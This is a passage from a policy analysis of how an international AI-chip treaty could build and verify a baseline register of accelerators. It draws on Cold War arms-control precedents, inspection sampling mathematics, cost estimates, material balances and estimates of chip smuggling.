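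The CFE parties planned for such revisions. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (1990), each state reported its equipment by type, unit and place when it signed, and then had 90 days to correct mistakes. The Soviet Union's first figures left out more than 6,000 items that other states thought should count. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the figures it corrected during this period included some of these items, among them the equipment of a paramilitary training organisation, which reduced the disputed number to almost 5,500. The protocol also required states to keep reporting an emptied site for three years if their forces still used it. A similar rule would be useful in a chip treaty, because an empty data centre still has the power and cooling to run chips again.

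The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare more of their history. In its first declaration, a state gives the location, quantity and a detailed inventory of its chemical weapons. It also declares any production facility it has had, and any chemical weapons it has transferred or received, since 1 January 1946.

MIRI's 120 days is generous by these standards, but the governments of 1987 and 1990 were counting their own weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that the smaller clusters would be ready in time. In their timetable, authorities find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest, down to 16, take up to two years. The draft therefore makes owners and governments responsible for a complete register about 20 months before its own designers expect one. A CFE-style correction period would solve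 this if it ran for two years for small clusters and stayed short for large ones. Scher and colleagues also consider staggering the legal deadlines by size, but they warn that later deadlines would leave more time to hide chips.

### How the Soviet Union moved its tanks before the count

A deadline for the first list does not stop a state from moving equipment out before the list is drawn up. On 18 November 1990, the day before the CFE Treaty was signed, delegates from the 22 states exchanged their data in Vienna. The Soviet figures were far lower than those Moscow had given earlier in the talks. American officials estimated the difference at 20,000 to 40,000 items.

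Much of the missing equipment was beyond the Ural Mountains, the eastern edge of the treaty's area. In June 1991 the Government of the USSR stated how much it had moved there between January 1989 and the signing, and where it had gone:

| | Moved east of the Urals | To units in the east | Into storage | For replacement and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,400 | 8,000 | 8,400 | none |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 11,200 | 4,700 | none |
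| Artillery pieces | 25,000 | 1,600 | 16,400 | 7,000 |
| Total | 57,300 | 20,800 | 29,500 | 7,000 |

When it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks west of the Urals. It had already moved away about four tanks for every five it left there. Moving them was legal because no treaty yet existed, and it was not entirely secret, since the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent figures to his American counterpart in October.

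The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) gave several reasons for the move. The Soviet Union was cutting its forces anyway and had agreed to leave Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and its defence establishment wanted to avoid destroying the equipment. The year before, American officials had told the committee that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 pieces, but the actual figure was about 23,000. The committee thought the only practical alternative would have been to negotiate faster.

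This dispute and the quarrel over naval infantry and coastal defence units delayed ratification until the parties settled both in Vienna on 14 June 1991. Moscow promised to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of equipment beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter as many as it had moved there. It also promised to report where the stored equipment was and to keep tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery apart, so that no division could collect a full set and return to Europe.

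These were political promises, unlike the legally binding statement on the naval and coastal units. Other states could look for evidence of destruction but had no right to inspect it on site. Russia, which inherited the pledge, did little at first. Six weeks before the deadline, one of its generals announced that the work was too expensive and asked for three more years, adding that weather and neglect had already ruined the equipment. In May 1996 the other parties gave Russia until 2000 and agreed to accept documents as evidence. They also agreed that Russia would display its weathered tanks with the hatches and engine covers open, so that visiting experts could look inside.

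### What a chip agreement could do about early movement

Chips would be much easier to move. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 accelerators with their servers weigh roughly 160 tonnes, as much as four tanks. Their owner can also keep using them from another continent (see the section on definitions).

The most direct remedy is to apply the treaty worldwide. American negotiators insisted on worldwide limits in the INF Treaty because the Soviet SS-20 missile was mobile, and under a limit for Europe alone, the missiles in Asia could have been moved back. A chip treaty can do the same if each party reports the chips its companies hold abroad as well as those on its own territory.

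Worldwide coverage does not help if a state moves chips to a country outside the treaty and leaves them out of its declaration. Following the Chemical Weapons Convention's look-back to 1946, each party could account for every covered chip it has received since some earlier date, including those it has sold, moved or scrapped, rather than only those it has on the baseline date. State A would then have to report 1,100,000 chips received and 40,000 scrapped. To hide 60,000, it would have to falsify records that its suppliers also hold. The date would have to be early enough that nobody had yet seen a reason to hide chips, but late enough for sales records to survive.

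Negotiators could also shorten the gap between signing and declaring. The CFE Treaty entered into force 20 months after it was signed. If a chip treaty took as long and then allowed MIRI's 120 days, the gap would be two years. The CFE parties applied some provisions provisionally before ratification, and a chip treaty could do the same with its first declaration and its rule on transfers from the day of signing.

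Scher and colleagues suggest that, before signing, governments track domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, disclose their major facilities voluntarily and use their intelligence services to record what others have. An early record of this kind allowed Western governments to see the drop in the Soviet figures. On the first day of the agreement, staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips. But a government that expects a treaty and acts years ahead could evade most of these measures, and the early disclosures that build confidence might also prompt it to start.

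### What owners and armed forces would hold back

Rivals could infer from a company's chip count what models it can train, and thieves and saboteurs could use a list of its sites. An intelligence agency would risk more, because the size of its data centres could be used to infer roughly how much material it can process. Companies and agencies would both object to a register that dozens of governments could read.

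States have accepted very different levels of openness. The INF memorandum included the coordinates of missile bases, and the published version gave a contact for questions about the site diagrams. For the 1991 START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union put coordinates and diagrams in a separate classified agreement. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can mark their declarations as confidential, and the convention's organisation restricts who may read them.

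Under MIRI's draft, military and intelligence sites must still appear in the register. The main concession is that they could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken the agreement if other parties thought it unfair. To protect commercial secrets, they suggest that international inspectors check only limited samples of sales records.

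Disclosure could also come in stages. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly statements before any binding limits. The statements would give the location and capacity of data centres but no model weights or algorithms.

Cryptography would let a state disclose its list in stages without being able to revise it. On the baseline date, the state would compute a short digital fingerprint of each site's entry, mixed with a secret random number, and give the other parties only the fingerprints. When it later revealed an entry and its random number, they could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nothing had changed. The state would need to reveal only the entries inspectors chose to check, so the rest of a long list could stay secret. This method cannot show that an entry was true to begin with, or that the list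 is complete.

Letting governments keep locations secret would be the most damaging concession. The largest data centres can be identified by their size and power supply, so secrecy would mainly protect small sites, which other states have the most trouble finding and which a cheating government would be most likely to use.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

Separate American rules already require some of this reporting. Exporters must say where controlled chips are going and who will use them, and the November 2026 rule on remote access requires some foreign data centres to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers these rules, and Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not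 be enough.

The proposed Chip Security Act would add checks after export. Huizenga (2025) offered a version to the House of Representatives in August 2025 as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require that AI chips have a means of location verification in place before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be close to a register.

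That version was still a discussion draft, and its text included an open question about what record the law would require. Its methods ranged from periodic on-site audits to a "ping" test, which estimates a chip's distance from trusted servers by timing its replies. It exempted chips not marketed for data centres and ruled out any duty to build location hardware into the chip. Avellar and Grunewald point out that ping tests reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has switched them on.

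None of these measures would count chips inside the United States. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the very largest clusters, those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100s), with their location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government preparing for a treaty could restore this duty with a lower threshold, without waiting for other countries.

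### State A's declaration

Suppose State A joins a treaty on MIRI's terms. Its government passes a reporting law, collects returns from cloud companies, universities and its own ministries, and compares them with import records. On day 120 it submits a register of 1,000,000 accelerators at 200 sites. Each entry gives the site's address, the model and number of its chips, how they are connected, and any serial numbers.

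| | In the register | What State A has |
|---|---|---|
| Newer accelerators | 600,000 | 660,000 |
| Older accelerators, at 0.25 H100-equivalents each | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Total accelerators | 1,000,000 | 1,060,000 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 700,000 | 760,000 |

The 60,000 missing chips make up less than 6 per cent of State A's stock by number, but almost 8 per cent of its computing power, because they are all newer models.

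Soon after the baseline date, State A moves 10,000 registered chips out of one site without giving 14 days' notice, which breaks the rule on transfers. Its next 90-day update is a false declaration because it repeats the old number for that site. The register still appears complete and consistent, and its total has not changed since the first day.

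## Checking the declared chips by inspection and sampling

State A's register is consistent, so inspectors can find its false entry only by comparing the register with the chips themselves. Baker outlines three types of inspection for this purpose. In a "diversion detection" inspection, inspectors pick identity numbers from a site's list and ask the operator to produce those chips. In an "undeclared item" inspection, they count the chips in the building and look up some of them on the list. In a "tampering detection" inspection, they check that the chips still have the features the treaty requires.

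Auditors test a warehouse's stock records in much the same way. Checking the list against the shelves exposes entries with no chip, and checking the shelves against the list exposes chips with no entry. One visit could combine all three inspections. Baker notes that New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, combined inspection types in this way.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. But the visits require the host's cooperation, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that inspections could raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

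### The INF baseline inspections of 1988

The INF Treaty gave inspectors 60 days to check national lists of 5,439 Soviet items and 2,332 American ones. Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections of American sites, and American teams inspected 129 of the 130 Soviet sites. The remaining site was the missile plant at Votkinsk, where American inspectors monitored the gates around the clock instead.

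The host had little time to prepare for each inspection. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country, but the team leader did not name the site until 4 to 24 hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and equipment from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to search the site, including any container or covered object large enough to hold a banned item. They could also check vehicles at the exits. Only the host's staff operated the cameras, but each side received a copy of every photograph.

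The inspections generally confirmed the lists. The two governments had already corrected some errors in a mid-1988 update, which reduced the number of Soviet sites from 133 to 130 because the first list had counted some facilities twice when they shared a location.

The growth from 2,619 missiles to 2,692, described in the previous section, overstates the correction to the Soviet figure, because the first total left out 84 Soviet cruise missiles of a type that the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed. With those included, the Soviet figure was 1,836, and the update changed it to 1,846. The same percentage correction, about 0.5 per cent, would be roughly 5,400 chips on State A's list, far fewer than the 28,000 calculated from the raw totals.

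Inspectors also needed to know exactly what a genuine missile looked like. The Soviets at first said that the SS-20 became so unstable outside its canister that nobody ever removed it. In his talk *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, recounts that the Soviets eventually took the missile out and separated its two stages, which the inspectors measured and weighed with American instruments. These measurements became the standard for all later inspections. A chip treaty could begin the same way, with inspectors recording the weight, power use and speed of a few specimens of each model.

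### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors would name one of State A's data centres before they reached it. State A would then have to stop all shipments and could no longer change the site's entry in the register. The 10,000 chips it moved weigh about 160 tonnes with their servers, so it would struggle to return them within nine hours unless they were close by. Cameras left from an earlier visit would show whether anyone had tried.

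The inspectors would then draw identity numbers at random from the frozen list. State A must not be able to predict the draw, but it also needs to know that the inspectors are not singling out a sensitive server. Each side could contribute a secret number to the draw and reveal it only after both had committed to their numbers.

Next, the operator would take the inspectors to each chip on the sample list. A dishonest operator might say that a missing chip had just left for another site. To limit this excuse, Baker suggests that data centres and storage sites keep every chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. For a chip with a private key, the inspectors would use the signing test from the previous section. The operator could cheat by passing their request over the network to the real chip in another building, so the inspectors should disconnect the server first. For older chips,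 they would have to rely on serial numbers and seals.

The inspectors would also test whether the chip is genuine. Baker designed the tampering inspection for chips with built-in verification features. For legacy chips, they could instead run a short standard calculation and compare the chip's speed and power use with those of the reference specimens. This would expose a dummy, or an older model labeled as a newer one.

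While some inspectors worked through the sample, others would count the chips in every server room. If they only counted, State A could fill the empty racks with 10,000 of the accelerators it had left off the list, and the total would be right even though the identity numbers were wrong. Baker would therefore have inspectors read the identity numbers of some of the chips they find. They would also look for chips in areas that supposedly have none, and compare the building with its declared plans to detect hidden rooms.

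Throughout the inspection, inspectors would watch the exits of the building and of any room they had not yet searched. Otherwise the operator could move chips from room to room ahead of them. INF inspectors needed to check only vehicles large enough to hold a missile, but a person could carry an accelerator out in a bag. State A would want to examine the inspectors' equipment for hidden spying functions, as the INF hosts did.

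### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip to notice that many are gone. Suppose a register lists N chips and M of them are missing. A chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − M/N. If the inspectors make n independent draws, the chance that every chip is present is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. They want a chance p of finding at least one missing chip, so they set

(1 − M/N)ⁿ = 1 − p

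and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N).

State A has moved 10,000 of its 1,000,000 listed chips, so M/N is 0.01. Inspectors need 230 checks for a 90 per cent chance of detection, since ln(0.1)/ln(0.99) is 229.1, and 459 checks for a 99 per cent chance. The formula assumes that inspectors can pick the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the checks needed if they never repeat a chip.

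| Missing chips, out of 1,000,000 listed | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 230 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 100 | 23,025 | 46,050 |
| 16 | about 144,000 | about 288,000 |

The number of chips inspectors must check depends on the proportion missing, not on the length of the list. If 100 chips were missing from a list of 10,000, inspectors would still need 230 checks. Sampling therefore works very efficiently against large diversions but poorly against small ones. To detect the loss of 16 newer chips, which is MIRI's threshold for a covered cluster, inspectors would have to examine a substantial part of State A's stock. Cameras and guards at the exits would be more useful for detecting a loss that small.

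The calculation also assumes that every check gives the right answer. If State A left convincing dummies in place of the missing chips and the inspectors' test caught only half of them, each check would have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a dummy. The inspectors would then need 460 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Sampling cannot reveal the 60,000 accelerators that State A left off its list, because inspectors select chips by their identity numbers on the register. Even checking all 1,000,000 entries would show only that 10,000 of the listed chips are missing. The INF inspections had the same limit. Lajoie stressed that the inspectors could visit only the sites on the list, and the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* acknowledged that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles.

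This limit mattered in 1990, when it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the INF Treaty. The treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles, so these did not appear on the Soviet list, and checking the list could not have revealed them. *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (Bush, 1991) gave Congress an account of them along with that year's findings.

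### How many sites to visit

If State A's 200 sites were similar in size, a random sample of 230 chips would include chips from about 137 of them. The inspectors would spend far more time travelling between sites than examining chips.

Inspectors could travel less by visiting a random sample of sites instead, but that would make detection much less likely. If they visit 20 of the 200 sites, they have only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the one from which State A moved the chips, however carefully they check each site. For a 90 per cent chance, they would have to visit 180.

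Choosing larger sites more often would help a little. Suppose the affected site listed 20,000 chips, or 2 per cent of the total, and half of them were missing. If inspectors made 20 draws, with each site's chance of selection proportional to its listed chips, they would reach that site about 33 per cent of the time. Four random checks there would have a 94 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

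The CFE Treaty relied on sampling sites from the start. Its *Protocol on Inspection* based the number of inspections on each state's "objects of verification", mostly military units, storage sites and other installations that held treaty-limited items. In the first 120 days, a state had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of these objects. The quota fell to 10 per cent a year while states destroyed their surplus, because inspectors could also attend the destruction outside the quota. It rose to 20 per cent for another 120 days after the reductions, then settled at 15 per cent a year. No country could use more than half of another's quota, and NATO members coordinated their visits to avoid sending two teams to the same place.

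States also had the right to demand challenge inspections of limited areas outside the declared sites. According to *Treaty Periods*, an account of the treaty's phases, the number of these inspections could not exceed 15 per cent of the quota for declared sites.

If State A had to accept the CFE's opening quota, inspectors could visit 40 of its sites and would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching the right one. If they instead visited 10 per cent of the sites each year, choosing from the full list every time, they would have a 27 per cent chance over three years. These odds might deter a state that feared the consequences of exposure, but they are too low for a first check of the list.

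The INF approach of visiting every site is better suited to a baseline, and it seems manageable for State A. The United States had twenty inspection teams in 1988, and at the same pace, twenty teams would finish State A's 200 sites in about 93 days. Accelerators are much more numerous than missiles, so the teams would have to count whole racks and check only a sample of the identity numbers.

After the baseline inspections, the INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A chip treaty could use a similar quota to discourage countries from removing chips later, with cameras to cover the time between visits.

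### What the inspections would cost

Baker estimates the direct cost of inspecting AI chips worldwide by comparing the task with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

| | IAEA | Baker's estimate for chips | Main assumptions for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 | Roughly similar, with room for growth | 100 to 1,000 large data centres, of which fewer hold cutting-edge AI chips |
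| Items examined a year | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips | 2.5 billion chips exist; a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year; inspectors want a 90% chance of detection |
| Output lost, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% | A violation needs 10,000 chips for a year; each check stops 100 chips for a day; AI chips make up the entire world economy |

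Baker concludes that the costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, which Baker defines as less than ten times as large, but cautions that the figures are extremely rough and not robust predictions.

Some of the assumptions were chosen to overstate the burden of inspection. If the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, as currently estimated, rather than the assumed 2.5 billion, inspectors looking for 10,000 missing chips would need only about 4,650 checks a year worldwide. The estimated share of output lost hardly depends on the number of chips, because a larger stock needs a proportionally larger sample. For State A, 230 checks that each stopped 100 chips for a day would take away 23,000 of its 365 million chip-days a year, again 0.006 per cent.

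Other assumptions make inspection look easy. A yearly check is reasonable if a violator needs 10,000 chips for a year, but 1,000 newer chips could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft in 12 days. To have a 90 per cent chance each month of noticing 1,000 missing chips, inspectors would have to make about 27,600 checks a year in State A alone. That is still fewer than the number of items the IAEA examines. The number of sites is a more serious problem, because a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would include many buildings that Baker's count of large data centres leaves out.

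Baker's estimate does not include a budget. For comparison, Richter puts the annual budget of the American INF inspection agency at $120 million. The agency had up to 200 experts and linguists to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors.

### Telling a mistake from a violation

Inspectors may fail to find a declared chip even when the state is honest, because technicians replace faulty boards, clerks mistype numbers, and some chips are always in repair. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the entries in an honest register are wrong, about the size of the INF correction. In 230 checks, inspectors would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and so of wrongly accusing the state if every missing chip counted as a violation.

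Inspectors could resolve many cases by checking more chips at the site where they first found one missing. If they check ten more at an honest site with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance that three or more of them are missing is about one in 70,000. At a site that has lost half its chips, the chance is about 95 per cent.

This works because State A took all its chips from one place. If it had taken 50 from each of its 200 sites, the gaps would look much more like ordinary mistakes, and inspectors would have to compare the overall rate of gaps with the rate expected from an honest state. In 1,000 checks, they would find about five gaps in an honest register with 0.5 per cent errors and about 15 in State A's. Detecting some missing chips takes 230 checks, but showing that too many are missing to be explained by clerical error can take several times as many.

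Inspectors should also look for surpluses that could account for missing chips. Clerical mistakes tend to leave a surplus, such as when a chip missing from one data centre turns up in another, but sending chips to a secret site does not. Inspectors should be able to check the operator's explanations. If the operator says that a chip is in a repair workshop, they can ask to see it there.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors first asked their escorts to clear up any ambiguity during the visit. If the escorts could not explain an object in question, the host had to photograph it. Within two hours of finishing, the team handed over a written report in English and Russian. The team could note unresolved ambiguities in it, and the host could add comments. Inspectors on both sides were not allowed to say whether the other side had complied with the treaty. Lajoie described the job as recording findings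 and sending them to Washington, where others judged compliance. A chip treaty could divide the work the same way, so that an inspector would not have to accuse a government because one board was missing.

Governments then took unresolved questions to a joint body. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met in Geneva to settle compliance questions and improve how the treaty worked, while the CFE parties had a Joint Consultative Group in Vienna. Much of this work concerned procedure. In March 1989, for example, the Soviet side refused to let American inspectors X-ray three railcars that were leaving Votkinsk with missile stages, because the two sides had not yet agreed that the equipment was ready for use. After the US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries met at the plant for five days and agreed on changes to how inspectors would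 operate the machine, without altering the treaty. In December, the commission's senior representatives signed a memorandum that standardised the inspection equipment.

A joint commission works well when both sides want an answer, but a cheating state can use it to delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that other parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The treaty could also make refusal itself a violation. If State A told the commission that the 10,000 missing entries were a clerical error, a fixed deadline would force it to produce the chips or show where they went.

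Parties also need to judge how much a confirmed discrepancy matters. *Net Benefit Analysis of US/Soviet Arms Control* reports that when the US Senate approved a later arms control treaty, it asked the president to list violations and probable violations of earlier agreements, explain how each case had ended, and compare their military significance. For chips, parties could compare computing power. Ten missing older chips have the computing power of 2.5 H100s, well below MIRI's threshold for a cluster. State A's 10,000 chips, if they are newer models, have the computing power of 10,000 H100s, enough to pass the draft's training limit in little more than a day.

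## Estimating how many chips were left off the list

Sampling the register cannot reveal the 60,000 chips that State A left off it. To estimate that number, other governments need a material balance, which the IAEA already uses to check whether plutonium or enriched uranium has gone missing from civilian plants. For chips, it looks like this:

gap = chips received − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips declared

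State A has exported none, so its gap is 60,000. But other governments have to estimate the first three numbers, and an error in any of them changes the gap. If their figure for deliveries could be wrong by 100,000 chips, they can conclude very little from a gap of 60,000.

### What chip makers' output shows

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half. Most of these companies do not publish how many they sell, so outsiders estimate the number from financial data. For AMD, Epoch AI estimates the revenue from AI chips and divides it by an estimated average price. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90 per cent confidence intervals is about twice the lower end.

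The Nvidia figures are the firmest, partly because the company has disclosed some shipments. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. The Amazon figures are the weakest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from two data-centre campuses that hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It estimates that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips in use and puts the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

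Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. This kind of check is hardest for a state with its own chip industry, because no foreign seller has matching records.

Inspectors could compare chip makers' totals with their suppliers' totals. An AI chip needs advanced logic silicon, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each the leading designers use. This method can also be far off. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, but Josh You and colleagues now think it got about 2 million.

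A treaty could produce much better estimates than these outside ones by requiring chipmakers to hand over lists of the chips they shipped, with identity numbers. The error would then depend mainly on what happened to the chips after the first sale.

### Who owns the world's chips

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71 per cent. These figures assign rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and they do not show which country the chips are in.

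Koopmanschap and Barten draw on this data for their total of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) gives the same total, 20.2 million, in H100-equivalents. The figure of 1.12 million for all of China also fits H100-equivalents better than a count of chips, since You and colleagues estimate that Huawei alone made about 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025. Huawei's chips add up to only about 710,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves room for the Nvidia chips that Chinese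 companies also bought.

The mix-up hardly affects the world total, since the number of chips sold also happens to be about 20 million. It matters for a single country, because a country with many weak chips has a much larger share of the world's chips than of the world's computing power.

Even a careful public count can contain errors large enough to matter in a balance. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "other" owners category. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the error had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

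The totals for the end of 2025 are also well out of date. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it supplies to Google, twice as much as in the second quarter. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and if it triples again in 2026, it will reach about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

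### Chips on the way to their owners

With sales growing this fast, many chips at any moment are in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but had only about 16 million running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

Sales figures do not show where chips are, either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chip. The assembler may be in another country.

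If State A's purchases followed the same pattern, it would have bought about a fifth of its 1,100,000 chips, or 220,000, in the three months before the baseline date. A two-week disagreement over which deliveries came before that date would shift the count by about 34,000 chips, more than half the gap. The parties would therefore have to count physical arrivals instead of sales, and each state would have to list chips in its ports, warehouses and assembly plants separately.

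### Failures and scrapping

State A says it has scrapped 40,000 chips, and outsiders have little to check this against. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals because it expects them to make little difference while the stock is growing so fast. That is reasonable for a world total, but the number of chips unaccounted for in one state's balance may be no larger than the number scrapped.

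Large training runs give a rough idea of how often chips fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta's engineers attributed 148 of these stops to faulty processors and 72 to the processors' high-bandwidth memory. If each of these 220 faults had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 per cent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year at that rate. The true loss was surely much smaller, since technicians can clear many faults with a restart or a repair, but Meta's count does not show how much smaller.

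Suppose State A's chips have been in service for a year on average. It would have lost about 11,000 chips at a permanent failure rate of 1 per cent a year, about 33,000 at 3 per cent, and about 99,000 at the extreme rate of 9 per cent. Its claim to have scrapped 40,000 is plausible. But if it had claimed 100,000, its accounts would have balanced exactly, and nobody could have refuted the claim from failure rates alone.

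Companies have better evidence. Makers keep records of the faulty chips they replace under warranty, and recyclers issue receipts. Inspectors could use both to narrow the range, although a maker may have repaired and resold a chip that its records list as faulty.

### Resale and smuggling

A resale within State A does not affect its national balance, but a sale abroad does. If a company sells 5,000 used chips to a foreign buyer and nobody records the export, State A will seem to be hiding 5,000 chips that it no longer has.

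Smuggling also makes the gap too large for countries that chips pass through, but it makes the gap too small for the country where they end up, because that country appears to have received fewer chips than it did. If State A had also smuggled in 50,000 chips and left them off its list, its gap would still be 60,000.

The best-studied case is smuggling from the United States and its partners into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) extrapolated from news reports of individual deals to estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They also found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they described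 this data as patchy and likely unreliable. In 2023 they had put the chance of smugglers bringing in more than 12,500 chips in 2024 at only 50 percent.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total up to the end of 2025 in two ways. The first, on the export side, starts from chips that prosecutors and journalists say have been diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second, on the Chinese side, multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each handles, and gives a median of about 700,000. The table compares the result with the CNAS estimate and with one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on the CNAS work. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

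| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25 per cent, but allows for 10 to 80 per cent.

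The known cases amount to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90% of that. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. The indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China, though other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. No court has yet tested these allegations. In a much smaller case, against the company Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s.

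The second large case is itself a material balance. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, values Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and reports that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

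C4ADS also searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their total value, about $13.4 million, is around 0.5 per cent of that in the Supermicro case, so inspectors who relied on shipping documents alone could miss almost all smuggled chips.

Customs totals can reveal more, because two countries record the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs offices can also classify the same goods differently. A treaty body that held every party's balance could make this comparison for all of them. If chips were missing from one country,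 inspectors would look for them in another before accusing anyone of hiding them.

### How strong the evidence against State A is

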